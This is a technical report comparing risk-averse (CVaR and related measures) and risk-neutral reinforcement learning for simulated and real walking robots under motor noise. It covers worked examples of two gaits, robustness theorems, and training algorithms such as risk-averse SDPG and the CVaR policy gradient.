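# Risk-averse and risk-neutral reinforcement learning under action noise: robustness, falls and the cost in average return

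## What do risk-neutral and risk-averse training each ask of a walking policy?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. Roboticists use it to teach simulated figures and real legged robots to walk. The program tries motor commands in a simulator, earns points for moving forward or following a commanded speed, and adjusts its behaviour over millions of steps. Chance affects every attempt, so the same program may score 5,000 points in one run and 500 in the next, when it trips. Standard training is risk-neutral because it maximises the average score. Risk-averse training maximises a quantity that gives bad runs more weight than good ones. Its proponents expect robots to fall less often and cope better when the motors do something other than what the program commanded, but they also expect a lower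 average score. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends heavily on how serious a fall is in the chosen task, the kind of motor error and the measure of a bad outcome, all of which differ between papers.

### The decision problem

The usual formal model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states s, a set of actions a, a transition kernel P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of each next state, a reward r(s, a) and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. For a walking robot the state holds joint angles and the velocities of the body, and the action is a list of motor commands, one for each joint. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy π is the rule that picks an action in each state; here it is a neural network. One run from start to finish is an episode, and its return is the sum of the rewards along the way, with later rewards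 discounted:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The return is random when anything in the episode is random. Risk-neutral training maximises its mean, E[R]. Researchers often train on the discounted sum of rewards and then report the undiscounted sum, as Zeng and Dixit (2025) do for a four-legged robot in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*.

Most methods for continuous motor commands train two networks side by side. The actor is the policy itself. The critic estimates the return that will follow from a state and an action, and training shifts the actor towards actions with higher estimates. An ordinary critic learns the mean future return Q from the Bellman equation, by which the value of an action equals its expected reward plus the discounted value of wherever it leads:

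Q(s, a) = E[r(s, a)] + γ E[Q(s′, π(s′))]

A distributional critic learns the whole distribution of future returns. *Improving Robustness via Risk Averse Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Zhang and Chen, 2020) represents this distribution with 51 sample returns for each state and action. A risk-averse actor needs something like this because the mean return doesn't show how bad the bad runs are.

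### What a fall costs in the standard tasks

Much of the evidence comes from a few simulated bodies. Hopper is a single leg that hops, Walker2d a flat two-legged figure, HalfCheetah a flat running cat with one front and one back leg, and Ant a four-legged body in three dimensions. All four run on the physics engine MuJoCo, and their actions are torques at the joints. BipedalWalker, a two-legged machine on slightly uneven ground, belongs to a separate family with simpler physics. The Farama Foundation maintains these tasks in a software library named Gymnasium. In *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments*, it dates the MuJoCo robot models to about 2012 and calls them unrealistic, though hundreds of papers or more have used them.

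A fall means the body leaves its upright range. It affects a return-based objective only through the points lost, and that loss differs sharply from task to task. The foundation documents the rules for *Bipedal Walker*, *Walker2D*, *Hopper*, *Ant* and *Half Cheetah* on separate pages.

| Task | What ends the episode | Penalty for a fall | Reward for each upright step |
|---|---|---|---|
| BipedalWalker | The hull touches the ground | 100 | None |
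| Walker2d | Torso height leaves 0.8–2.0 m, or the torso leans more than 1 radian | None | 1 |
| Hopper | Torso height drops to 0.7 m, or the torso leans 0.2 radians | None | 1 |
| Ant | Torso height leaves 0.2–1.0 m | None | 1 |
| HalfCheetah | Nothing before the time limit | None | None |

In Walker2d and Hopper, a robot that falls loses the reward it would have earned in the rest of the episode. The forward reward in Walker2d equals the speed in metres per second, so a policy that runs at 4 m/s earns 5 points a step, including 1 for staying upright, and about 5,000 over the full 1,000 steps. (The penalty for large torques subtracts at most 6 points from that total.) If the robot falls after 100 steps it gets only about 500, while a fall on the last step loses it almost nothing. BipedalWalker is stricter, because a walker earns a little over 300 points for covering the whole course and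 loses 100 of them if it falls, even near the end. In HalfCheetah, a robot that lands on its back continues the episode and earns reward for whatever forward speed it can manage.

The documentation lists a large penalty for falling only in BipedalWalker, although Singh and colleagues gave such a penalty as their reason for choosing BipedalWalker, HalfCheetah and Walker2d. Recent changes to the tasks do not explain the discrepancy. The older Gym page *Half Cheetah* lists only a running reward and a control cost, and the Gym page for Walker2d adds only a bonus for staying alive. Results on HalfCheetah can therefore show how well a policy keeps its speed under noise, but they are not evidence about falls themselves.

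Smaller changes between versions also affect comparisons. Before version 5, Walker2d's right foot had a friction of 0.9 and its left foot 1.9, and the software gave the upright bonus even on the step when the robot fell.

These tasks have little randomness. Farama Foundation's *MuJoCo* places it in the starting state, and in Walker2d the random offset to each starting position and velocity is at most 0.005. The physics after that is deterministic, so two episodes of a fixed policy can differ only because of the starting offset or because the policy picks its actions partly at random. This is a problem for a risk-averse objective, which is no different from a risk-neutral one if every return is the same, because the worst tenth of the returns then has the same mean as the whole set.

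There is no standard reward for real quadrupeds, so each research group writes its own. Zeng and Dixit reward the Unitree Go2, a commercial robot, for matching a commanded velocity and subtract points for roll, pitch and vertical motion; none of their nine reward terms is a fixed penalty for falling. Schneider, Frey and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Risk-Aware Quadrupedal Locomotion using Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, train the robot ANYmal with a reward for staying alive and collision penalties that grow with the force of the impact. The same degree of caution in the objective can therefore produce different behaviour on two robots because one loses more points for a fall.

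### Errors between command and motor

Action noise is random error between the action a policy commands and the torque or joint target that the body receives. In the simplest kind, additive noise, the policy commands an action a and the body receives a + ε, where ε is drawn afresh at every step from a normal distribution with mean zero. Singh and colleagues added this kind of noise to their simulated walkers and scaled it to the largest action each task allows. In BipedalWalker the noise is added to torques, which are the default form of control in the version they used, according to *BipedalWalker v2*, a reference page on GitHub. The errors are mostly small and partly cancel over successive steps.

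Random replacement, by contrast, sends the body a randomly drawn action with probability p and otherwise sends exactly what the policy commanded. At p = 0.1, about nine in ten commands arrive intact, but a replaced one may drive a joint at full strength in the wrong direction.

A delay delivers the right command too late. Zeng and Dixit held back joint commands by 0.05 seconds in one of their tests. Their policy sends the real robot 50 commands a second, so a delay of that size is two and a half commands long. Changed motor gain is an error of strength. The policy for the Go2 outputs target angles for the joints, and a low-level controller converts the gap between target and actual angle into torque:

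torque = k_p × (target angle − actual angle) − k_d × joint speed

On the robot, the gain k_p is 25 and k_d is 0.5. In training, Zeng and Dixit randomly varied the gain between 22 and 27. Randomly varying simulator settings like this is called domain randomisation. In the test, they drew the gain from 10 to 50. At a gain of 10, the motor supplies only 40 per cent of the usual torque for the same gap in position.

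Delay and gain errors are usually systematic. A weak motor is too weak on every step, so the errors don't cancel, and a policy that tolerates additive noise may not tolerate them. In the MDP, all of these disturbances replace the transition kernel P with another and leave the states, actions and rewards unchanged. A delay fits this description only if the state also records the commands that have been sent but not yet applied. The nominal environment is the simulator with the original P, in which the policy trained.

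### Measuring a risky return

Suppose a robot can walk with a fast gait or a cautious one. The fast gait returns 5,000 points if the robot stays upright and 500 if it falls, which happens with probability 0.10. The cautious gait returns 4,300 points if the robot stays upright and 800 if it falls, which happens with probability 0.01. These figures are plausible for Walker2d, where the fast gait corresponds to the 4 m/s runner above. The mean return is 4,550 for the fast gait and 4,265 for the cautious one, so risk-neutral training selects the fast gait for its 285 extra points, even though it falls ten times as often.

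Variance, the mean squared distance from the average, is the oldest measure of risk. Its square root, the standard deviation, is 1,350 for the fast gait and about 348 for the cautious one. An objective might subtract a multiple of the variance from the mean, but variance also counts unusually good runs as risk. Such an objective also favors doing very little. A Walker2d policy that learned to stand still for 1,000 steps would collect about 1,000 points with hardly any variance.

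Value-at-risk (VaR) describes only the lower tail of the return. At risk level α, it is the α-quantile of the return, the smallest value η for which the probability of a return at or below η is at least α. At α = 0.10, the fast gait has a VaR of 500 and the cautious gait 4,300. At α = 0.11, falls no longer fill the whole tail, so the fast gait's VaR rises to 5,000 and the fast gait looks better. VaR depends on where the tail ends, not on how low the returns inside it are, so the comparison at α = 0.11 would be the same if a fall reduced the return by ten times as much.

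Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) repairs this by averaging over the tail. It is the mean of the worst fraction α of returns; for 1,000 test episodes at α = 0.1, one averages the lowest 100. For the fast gait the worst tenth consists entirely of falls, so CVaR is 500. For the cautious gait the worst tenth contains all the falls, which make up one hundredth of the episodes, and nine hundredths of ordinary walking:

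(0.01 × 800 + 0.09 × 4,300) / 0.10 = 3,950

Singh and colleagues write CVaR as the expected return given that the return lies at or below VaR. That definition is sound for smooth distributions and goes wrong where many episodes share the same return. At α = 0.25 the VaR of the fast gait is 5,000, every episode lies at or below 5,000, and the formula gives back the plain mean of 4,550 where the mean of the worst quarter is 3,200. A second form, due to Rockafellar and Uryasev, avoids the trouble, and Zeng and Dixit adopt it:

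CVaR_α(R) = maximum over η of { η − E[(η − R)⁺] / α }

Here (η − R)⁺ is the shortfall of the return below a threshold η, or zero if there is none. VaR is always one of the thresholds that attain the maximum. For the cautious gait at α = 0.1, VaR is 4,300 and the mean shortfall is 0.01 × 3,500 = 35, so the formula again gives 4,300 − 35/0.1 = 3,950. This form suits training because it replaces a calculation on ranked episodes with an ordinary expectation, which a program can estimate from samples, and one extra number, η, to adjust.

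| Risk level α | CVaR, fast gait | CVaR, cautious gait |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 500 | 800 |
| 0.10 | 500 | 3,950 |
| 0.25 | 3,200 | 4,160 |
| 0.50 | 4,100 | 4,230 |
| 0.75 | 4,400 | 4,253 |
| 1.00 | 4,550 | 4,265 |

For α ≥ 0.1, the CVaR is 5,000 − 450/α for the fast gait and 4,300 − 35/α for the cautious one. The two are equal at α = 415/700, or about 0.59, so the fast gait still has the higher CVaR under a mildly risk-averse objective such as α = 0.75. At α = 0.1, a policy that stands still has a CVaR of about 1,000, which is higher than the fast gait's but lower than the cautious gait's. Whether strongly risk-averse training produces a cautious walker or a motionless one therefore depends partly on whether it finds a cautious gait.

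Papers use opposite conventions for α. Zeng and Dixit treat values near 1 as risk-neutral and values near 0 as highly cautious. Singh and colleagues treat α = 0 as risk-neutral, and their estimate averages the worst 1 − α of the samples. So α = 0.1 means averaging the worst tenth of returns under the first convention and the worst nine tenths under the second. With the two gaits above, training would produce the cautious gait in the first case and the fast one in the second. In this report, α is always the fraction of worst returns in the average, so α = 1 is risk-neutral, and we convert values from papers that use the other convention.

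Static CVaR applies to the return of the whole episode, measured from its start, as in Zeng and Dixit's formulation. Per-state CVaR applies to the remaining return and is recomputed in every state. Schneider and colleagues, for example, use their distributional critic to compute a risk-adjusted value for each state. Most actor-critic methods maximise the per-state form. The two forms can lead to different behaviour late in an episode. Once a robot has earned more than the threshold η, its episode can no longer end up in the tail, provided later rewards are not negative, so later outcomes stop affecting the static objective. Under the per-state form, the worst outcomes still ahead count as much as before.

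The exponential criterion works without any cut-off:

−(1/λ) log E[exp(−λR)], with λ > 0

Low returns make exp(−λR) large and so dominate the average. For small λ, the criterion is close to the mean minus λ/2 times the variance, and it approaches the mean as λ approaches 0. At λ = 0.0001, the criterion is about 4,450 for the fast gait and 4,260 for the cautious one. At λ = 0.001, it is about 2,710 for the fast gait and 4,020 for the cautious one. The effect of λ, unlike that of α, depends on the scale of the reward, so the same λ produces much stronger risk aversion if every reward is multiplied by ten.

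Distortion measures form a wider family, to which CVaR belongs. They rank the outcomes from worst to best, replace each cumulative probability τ with a distorted value g(τ), and take the mean under the new probabilities. Schneider and colleagues use two such measures. One is CVaR, with g(τ) = min(τ/α, 1). The other is the Wang measure, which originated in the pricing of insurance:

g(τ) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(τ) + β)

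Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The measure is risk-neutral at β = 0, risk-averse when β is positive, and risk-seeking when β is negative, which CVaR cannot be. (Schneider and colleagues use β for the parameter of both measures, so in their paper the neutral setting is β = 1 under CVaR and β = 0 under Wang.) At β = 1, the Wang measure raises the fast gait's probability of a fall from 0.10 to 0.39 and the cautious gait's from 0.01 to 0.09. Their values become about 3,250 and 3,980, respectively, and the preference switches to the cautious gait near β = 0.34. The Wang measure gives good outcomes less weight but still counts them, whereas CVaR ignores everything above its cut-off.

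Maximising CVaR can also be read as maximising the average return in an imagined world where falls happen more often than in the simulator. At α = 0.25, the distortion multiplies the probability of a fall by four, to 0.40 for the fast gait and 0.04 for the cautious one. The ordinary means under those probabilities are 3,200 and 4,160, as in the table.

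## Why would caution in training protect against noise the policy never met?

CVaR can be read as an average return in a world with more falls, and this reading is also the main theoretical argument for robustness. A policy that does well on average after the worst permitted change to its simulator does at least as well after any other permitted change, including changes that nobody simulated. The argument is sound, but the set of permitted changes is narrow and excludes most motor noise.

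### CVaR as the worst of many averages

Take the possible outcomes of a fixed policy and multiply the probability of each one by a weight ξ. The weights can't be negative, and the new probabilities must still add up to one, so E[ξ] = 1. CVaR is the lowest average return that any such reweighting produces when no weight exceeds 1/α:

CVaR_α(R) = minimum of E[ξR] over all ξ with 0 ≤ ξ ≤ 1/α and E[ξ] = 1

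Mathematicians call this the dual form. It follows from Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula. For any permitted ξ and any threshold η,

E[ξR] = η − E[ξ(η − R)] ≥ η − E[ξ(η − R)⁺] ≥ η − E[(η − R)⁺]/α

The equality holds because the weights average one. The first inequality holds because the positive part of η − R is never smaller than η − R, and the second because no weight exceeds 1/α. CVaR is the largest value the right-hand side can take, so no reweighting brings the average below it. The average equals CVaR when every return below VaR has weight 1/α, every return above VaR has weight zero, and returns exactly at VaR have whatever weight makes the weights average one.

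At α = 0.1, this reweighting makes falls ten times as likely for both gaits. The probability of a fall rises to 1 for the fast gait and 0.10 for the cautious one, and the average returns under these probabilities equal the earlier CVaRs of 500 and 3,950.

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) expresses every coherent risk measure as a worst-case average. A coherent measure is concave, never falls when every return improves, and shifts and scales with the returns. The Wang measure is coherent, according to *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Rigter, 2023). The mean minus a multiple of the variance is not coherent, because it can fall when every return improves if the spread also grows enough. An objective that penalises variance therefore cannot generally be interpreted as a worst-case average.

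### From returns to transition probabilities

Motor noise acts on the transition kernel, one step at a time, and a theorem about reweighted returns is of little use until someone connects the two. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, made the connection in their Proposition 1. They work with costs; in terms of returns the result is as follows. Imagine an adversary who multiplies each transition probability P(sₜ | sₜ₋₁) of a fixed policy by a factor δₜ, in such a way that the results are still probabilities. Along every possible trajectory the product of the factors must respect a budget:

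δ₁ × δ₂ × … × δ_T ≤ 1/α

The lowest average return that the adversary can cause then equals the static CVaR of the original return. At α = 0.1, the adversary can multiply the probability of any trajectory by at most 10. If it makes an early stumble 5 times as likely, it can make the rest of that trajectory at most twice as likely.

The probability of a trajectory is the product of its transition probabilities, so when the adversary multiplies each transition probability by a factor, the trajectory's probability is multiplied by the product of those factors. That product is a weight ξ of the kind in the dual form. Conversely, any reweighting of whole trajectories splits into one factor per step, equal to the new probability of the next state, given everything so far, divided by the old one.

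The phrase "given everything so far" matters because the adversary generally needs the whole history, as Grand-Clément notes. Chow and colleagues write the factors as if they depended only on the present and next state. Suppose a robot takes two steps, each clean with probability one half, and earns a point for each clean step. At α = 0.75 its CVaR is 2/3 of a point. To bring the average down to that, the adversary must always spoil the second step when the first was clean. If the state after the first step doesn't record whether it was clean, an adversary who sees only the state can lower the average only to 5/6. Chow and colleagues' slip leaves the guarantee intact, because an adversary with less information can't do more damage.

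Now suppose motor noise raises the probability of a fall to 0.25 for the fast gait and 0.03 for the cautious gait, while the returns of upright and fallen runs stay the same.

| Simulator | Falls, fast gait | Mean return, fast gait | Falls, cautious gait | Mean return, cautious gait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.10 | 4,550 | 0.01 | 4,265 |
| With motor noise | 0.25 | 3,875 | 0.03 | 4,195 |
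| Worst case at α = 0.1 | 1.00 | 500 | 0.10 | 3,950 |

The cautious gait now has the higher mean return, so even an engineer who cares only about the average should prefer it if the real motors are this noisy. When noise multiplies both gaits' falls by the same factor k, the cautious gait's mean is 4,300 − 35k and the other gait's is 5,000 − 450k, so the cautious gait has the higher mean when k exceeds about 1.69. This threshold is the reciprocal of 0.59, the risk level at which the two gaits' CVaRs were equal.

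The theorem sets a lower bound for each gait but doesn't rank the gaits under any particular noise. If the noise tripled the cautious gait's fall rate and left the fast gait's at 0.10, the fast gait would still have the higher average return, 4,550 to 4,195.

Chow and colleagues also tried the idea on a map of 64 by 53 cells with 80 obstacles. A vehicle pays 1 for each move and 40 for hitting an obstacle, which ends the run, and with probability 0.05 it moves to a random neighbouring cell. They computed one policy at α = 1 and another at α = 0.11 on the original map. They then shifted each obstacle by one cell with probability one half and ran each policy 400 times, over 20 altered maps. The risk-neutral policy failed more than 120 times and the risk-averse policy 5 times. On successful runs the cautious routes cost 18.9 on average against 18.1, about 4 per cent more. (The dynamic programming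 behind these policies has a flaw, so they may not be exactly optimal for CVaR.)

The result is encouraging, but it doesn't test Proposition 1. Moving an obstacle can make a previously safe path end in a collision, which reweighting the old outcomes can't do. The cautious policy presumably survived because it had learned from random moves in training to keep its distance from obstacles, and that distance also helped when the obstacles moved. A wider stance or a slower step might help a cautious walker in the same way, but only if its training includes something like those random moves.

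### When the worst can happen at every step

Osogami (2012), in *Robustness and risk-sensitivity in Markov decision processes*, had already proved an equivalence for a different objective, nested CVaR, which applies CVaR at every step rather than once to the whole return. It takes the CVaR of what follows the last decision, then the CVaR of that result plus the reward one step earlier, and so on back to the start. The result equals the policy's worst average return in a robust MDP, a decision problem in which a policy's score is its average return under the worst transition probabilities in a stated set. For nested CVaR, that set allows each transition probability to rise by a factor of up to 1/α at every step, regardless of what happened before, with no budget shared across steps.

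Rigter gives an example in which higher costs are worse. A system makes two random transitions, each with two equally likely outcomes, so there are four possible final costs. At α = 0.5, static CVaR is the average of the two highest costs, 2 and 4, which is 3. Nested CVaR is calculated as if the bad outcome happens both times, which gives 4.

The gap can become very large over a thousand steps. Suppose random replacement spoils one motor command in ten, and each spoiled command lowers the return by the same amount. An episode of 1,000 steps then has 100 spoiled commands on average, and the worst tenth of episodes have about 117. Static CVaR at α = 0.1 therefore prepares the policy for about 117 spoiled commands. Nested CVaR at the same level prepares it for 1,000, because it raises the probability of a spoiled command tenfold at every step, from 0.1 to 1. No gait works when every command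 is spoiled, so a policy trained against that case gains little by trying to walk.

Chow and colleagues call nested risk very conservative for this reason, but static risk can be more conservative when the only mishap is a single rare fall. If the fast gait's total probability of 0.10 comes from an equal chance of falling at each of 1,000 steps, a tenfold rise at every step brings the total to 0.65, while the static worst case brings it to 1. A trajectory contains at most one fall, so the static adversary can use its entire budget on it. Static CVaR therefore protects more strongly against rare disasters than against disturbances that recur, such as motor noise, which is present at every step.

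Nested risk is easier to optimize because its uncertainty set is rectangular, meaning that the adversary's choice in one state does not restrict its choice in another. Ordinary dynamic programming can therefore find the best policy. Under static CVaR, the adversary has one budget for all steps, so its choice at one step limits its choices at the others. Per-state CVaR matches neither theorem exactly, because it gives the adversary a new whole-trajectory budget in each state the robot reaches.

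### The exponential criterion and worst-case control

The exponential criterion from the two-gait comparison also has a worst-case form. It puts a price on changes to the probabilities where CVaR puts a hard limit:

−(1/λ) log E[exp(−λR)] = minimum over Q of { E_Q[R] + KL(Q, P)/λ }

P is the original distribution over trajectories, Q is the adversary's, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average under Q of log(Q/P). With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. The divergence is zero if Q equals P and grows as the two separate. At λ = 0.001 the adversary's best choice raises the fast gait's probability of a fall from 0.10 to 0.91 and the cautious gait's from 0.01 to 0.25. (Osogami proved the step-by-step version, in which the divergences of single transitions add up along the trajectory. He prints the penalty with a factor λ where the standard formula, as in Grand-Clément, has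 1/λ.)

A rearrangement shows that, in any altered simulator Q, the average return is at least the value of the criterion minus KL(Q, P)/λ. Unlike the guarantee for CVaR, which ends abruptly, this one weakens steadily as the simulator changes more.

Control engineers knew a version of this link long before deep reinforcement learning. Singh and colleagues trace the relation between risk-sensitive and worst-case methods back to Jacobson's 1973 work on linear systems with an exponential criterion. The divergence formula explains this relation. If the noise is normal with standard deviation σ, an adversary who shifts its mean by w at one step adds w²/(2σ²) nats to the divergence. The controller then plays a game against an adversary who may choose any disturbance but is penalized in proportion to its square. In a linear system with quadratic costs, this game yields the same controller as the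 exponential criterion.

A penalty on squared disturbances is also central to H∞ control, a method from the 1980s. It is used to design a controller that keeps the sum of a system's squared errors below a fixed multiple of the sum of the squared disturbances, whatever the disturbances are. Usually many controllers meet such a bound. Glover and Doyle (1988), in *Relations between H∞ and risk sensitive controllers*, proved that the one that maximises a certain entropy integral is also optimal for the long-run risk-sensitive problem.

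In *State-space formulae for all stabilizing controllers that satisfy an H∞-norm bound* (1988), the system moves according to ẋ = Ax + B₁w + B₂u, where x is the state, w the disturbance and u the control. If B₁ equals B₂, the disturbance adds directly to the motor command, so the method protects against the worst additive action error of a given size. Action-robust MDPs later built the same idea into reinforcement learning. But a walking robot is far from linear, since its dynamics change abruptly each time a foot lands, so the equivalence is at best a guide to small disturbances around a steady gait. The equivalence also requires σ to be positive, because with no noise in the training simulator the penalty on w is infinite and the exponential criterion is just the ordinary return.

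### Why motor noise exceeds the budget

If the adversary spreads a budget of 10 evenly over 1,000 steps, it can multiply a probability by only about 1.0023 at each step. An error that normally occurs on 1 step in 100 can then occur on about 1.0023 steps in 100. The budget is easily large enough for one extra fall, but hardly large enough for a motor that performs somewhat worse than expected throughout the episode.

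Gaussian noise makes the problem plain. Suppose that the simulator contains normally distributed torque noise and that the noise in the real motors has a standard deviation σ′ half as large again. The divergence for one joint at one step is

log(σ/σ′) + σ′²/(2σ²) − 1/2 = −0.405 + 1.125 − 0.5 ≈ 0.22 nats

Walker2d has six torques, so the divergence is about 1.3 nats a step and 1,300 nats over a full episode. (This assumes the next state reveals the torque errors, as it does if the physics is otherwise deterministic.) Any change that respects CVaR's limit of 1/α has a divergence of at most log(1/α), which is 2.3 nats at α = 0.1. The noisier motors exceed that total on the second step. They can break the limit on the first draw, because it applies to every trajectory separately and a single error of more than about 3.1 of the old standard deviations is already over ten times as likely as before.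 The exponential criterion gives no useful guarantee either, because at λ = 0.001 it subtracts 1,000 points for each nat, or about 1.3 million points for an episode worth 5,000.

A trajectory-level guarantee is therefore useless here, but it also demands far more than an engineer needs. A thousand small torque errors make almost every trajectory improbable under the old simulator, and yet the robot may walk at nearly the same speed and fall only a little more often. What matters for the average is the distribution of returns. Let F(r) be the probability of a return of r or less in training and F′(r) the same probability under the new noise. If

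F′(r) ≤ F(r)/α for every r

then the average return under the noise is at least the CVaR from training. The reason is that the return at any quantile u of the noisy distribution is no lower than the return at quantile αu of the original, and the average of the latter over all u is CVaR. Osogami uses the same relaxation within a single step, where he replaces the limits on separate outcomes with limits on cumulative probabilities and finds that the worst case stays the same.

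In the noisy row of the table, both gaits meet this condition at α = 0.1 because falls rise by factors of 2.5 and 3, but training does not guarantee this. The condition depends on how a particular gait responds to a particular noise. To check it, an engineer has to run the robot under that noise, and that run already gives the average return.

The condition also fails easily if noise slows every run. Suppose the cautious gait still falls with probability 0.03, but its upright runs return 3,900 points instead of 4,300. Its average is then 3,807, below the supposed floor of 3,950. Only one episode in a hundred returned less than 4,300 in training, but with this noise every episode does. CVaR can protect against more frequent falls because some training runs ended in falls, but this protection doesn't extend to a general loss of speed because no upright training run was this slow.

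Domain randomisation has the same limit. If Zeng and Dixit drew the motor gain uniformly from their training range of 22 to 27, a reweighting at α = 0.1 can put all the weight on the weakest tenth of that range, from 22 to 22.5. It cannot put any weight on the gain of 10 in their test, which had probability zero in training. If the Go2 copes with a gain of 10, it must be because a gait suited to the weaker motors in the training range also suits still weaker ones. This is a plausible claim about mechanics, but it doesn't follow from the dual form.

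### A simulator with nothing to reweight

The MuJoCo tasks pose a more basic problem. Their only randomness is the small starting offset, and Singh and colleagues train deterministic policies, so each state and action leads to exactly one future, and the only permitted weight on it is 1. The starting offset gives static CVaR a little variation to act on, but it creates no uncertainty for a critic that is given the current state. Only BipedalWalker has a substantial source of chance, since its uneven ground differs between episodes and the walker senses just part of it through ten rangefinder readings.

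Exploration doesn't supply the missing randomness. Singh and colleagues do add normal noise to the actions while they collect data, with a standard deviation of 0.3. But the critic receives the action that the robot actually took, noise included, and the training target assumes that the policy will act without noise from the next state on. The target for each sample of the return is

reward + γ × (a sample from the critic at the next state and the policy's action there)

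In a deterministic simulator, all the spread in this target comes from the critic's estimate at the next state, multiplied by γ. If the updates were exact, the spread would shrink toward zero. With γ = 0.99, a spread of 1,000 points would fall to about 0.04 after a thousand rounds of updates.

A real critic is a neural network with limited accuracy, so some spread probably remains in its predicted returns. The theory does not cover this spread, so its meaning has to be inferred. One plausible source is smoothing, because a network treats similar states and actions alike. Where a slightly different torque decides between recovery and a fall, the network may fit the two very different returns as a single wide distribution. A risk-averse actor would then avoid situations in which a small motor error is dangerous. This would explain how caution could help against action noise absent from training,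 though the degree of protection would depend on the network's size and training, and no longer on α in any way that the theorem describes.

Other sources of spread in the critic's return estimates are less helpful. The critic learns from stored transitions while the policy keeps changing, so its estimates may mix the returns of several policies. If the software treats the time limit as a real ending, identical poses have different remaining returns depending on how late in the episode they occur. The spread may also be error in parts of the state space that the robot has seldom visited. Rigter separates aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness that remains even with perfect knowledge, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge and shrinks with more data. In these simulators, any spread around a fixed policy's return is epistemic or an artefact of the fitting. An actor that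 avoids this spread is avoiding situations where the critic's estimates are unreliable, and the robot may or may not fall there.

A simple experiment could separate these explanations. It would start from a saved simulator state, apply small random errors to the next few torques, record the returns over many repetitions, and compare their spread with the spread the critic predicts. A close match across many states would support the smoothing account. Singh and colleagues plot the returns of their test episodes at each noise level but do not compare them with what the critic had learned.

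## How is a policy trained on its worst outcomes?

Some algorithms estimate the worst outcomes with a distributional critic, while others run whole episodes and rank them by return. This choice determines how much data training needs. It also affects whether training maximises static CVaR, which is the quantity in the robustness theorem, or only a similar quantity.

### Learning from a critic's lowest samples

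Singh and colleagues call their algorithm risk-averse SDPG (sample-based distributional policy gradient). A replay pool stores the robot's experience as transitions, each containing a state s, an action a, a reward r and the next state s′. Every round of training draws 256 transitions from the pool. The critic G turns a state, an action and a random number q into one possible return, so 51 random numbers from a standard normal distribution give 51 sample returns.

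For each transition the program computes 51 target samples,

z̃ₖ = r + γ G̃(q̃ₖ | s′, π̃(s′))

where G̃ and π̃ are copies of the critic and the actor kept for this purpose. It then draws 51 predictions zᵢ = G(qᵢ | s, a) for the action the robot really took and sorts them from lowest to highest. The critic learns by reducing the quantile Huber loss over all pairs of predictions and targets:

loss = (1/51²) Σᵢ Σₖ |τᵢ − 1{z̃ₖ < zᵢ}| × L(z̃ₖ − zᵢ), with τᵢ = (2i − 1)/102

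The term 1{…} is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. L(v) is v²/2 for errors smaller than 1 and |v| − 1/2 for larger ones, so a big error counts in proportion to its size rather than its square. The factor in front makes the loss lopsided. The lowest prediction has τ = 1/102, and lying above a target costs it 101 times as much as lying the same distance below one. It therefore settles where roughly one target in a hundred is lower, while the middle prediction, with τ = 1/2, settles near the median. (In the paper's background section the samples run from highest to lowest, which would pair the highest sample with the lowest quantile. The algorithm itself sorts them the right way round.)

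The actor then shifts its weights θ along the batch average of

∇_θ π_θ(s) × ∇ₐ [(z₁ + … + z_m)/(αn)] at a = π_θ(s)

where n = 51 and m is αn rounded down. The bracket is the critic's estimate of CVaR. Its gradient with respect to a shows how the lowest returns would change if each torque were slightly different, and the other factor converts the desired change in torque into a change in the weights. At α = 0.1 the actor learns from the 5 lowest samples. At α = 1 it uses all 51, which gives ordinary risk-neutral SDPG.

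Risk-averse and risk-neutral training are otherwise identical, so risk-averse training adds no computation. It also wastes no data, because every stored transition trains the critic, including those from successful runs. But the risk-averse actor learns only from the critic's lowest return samples. These are probably the least accurate, because very low returns become rare in the stored data once the robot can walk.

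Representing the distribution by samples also avoids an assumption about its shape. Tang and colleagues' worst-case policy gradients, a method from 2019, treat the return as normally distributed, which gives a closed formula for CVaR:

mean − standard deviation × φ(Φ⁻¹(α))/α

Here φ is the standard normal density. The formula is inaccurate for a walker that either falls or doesn't, because its returns form two clusters, which a normal distribution fits badly. For the fast gait at α = 0.1, the formula gives about 2,180 points, while the true CVaR is 500. At α = 0.75 it ranks the gaits in the wrong order, giving about 4,120 for the cautious one and 3,980 for the fast one, when the true values are 4,253 and 4,400.

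### Learning from whole episodes

The CVaR policy gradient, which Tamar and colleagues derived in 2015, works without a critic. It requires a policy that picks its actions partly at random, with probability π_θ(a | s). The program runs N episodes with this policy and finds q̂, the α-quantile of their returns. In the form that Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization*, give, the weights then move along

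(1/(αN)) × Σ over episodes with Rᵢ ≤ q̂ of (Rᵢ − q̂) × Σₜ ∇_θ log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ)

The same update follows from Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula. At the best threshold η, a small change in η leaves the value unchanged, so the gradient comes only from the policy's effect on the average shortfall E[(η − R)⁺]/α. The physics doesn't depend on the policy parameters θ, so changing θ alters an episode's probability only through the probabilities of its actions. The update therefore contains the logarithms of the action probabilities but not the transition kernel.

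The factor Rᵢ − q̂ is never positive, so each update makes the actions of the worst episodes less likely, in proportion to how far their returns fell below q̂, and no episode's actions are ever reinforced. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) reports that Greenberg and colleagues named this "blindness to success" in 2022. At α = 0.1 the method also discards nine episodes in ten, so to learn from 100 full-length Walker2d episodes, it has to simulate 1,000 of them, or a million steps.

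The gradient can also vanish. Suppose the program runs 100 episodes of the fast gait at α = 0.1. If at least 10 end in a fall, the tenth-lowest return, q̂, is 500. Every episode in the tail then has a weight of zero, and the policy doesn't change. If 9 or fewer end in a fall, q̂ is 5,000 and each fall has a weight of −4,500. With a fall probability of 0.10, about 55 per cent of batches leave the policy unchanged. A policy that fell half the time would need more improvement, but almost no batch would change it.

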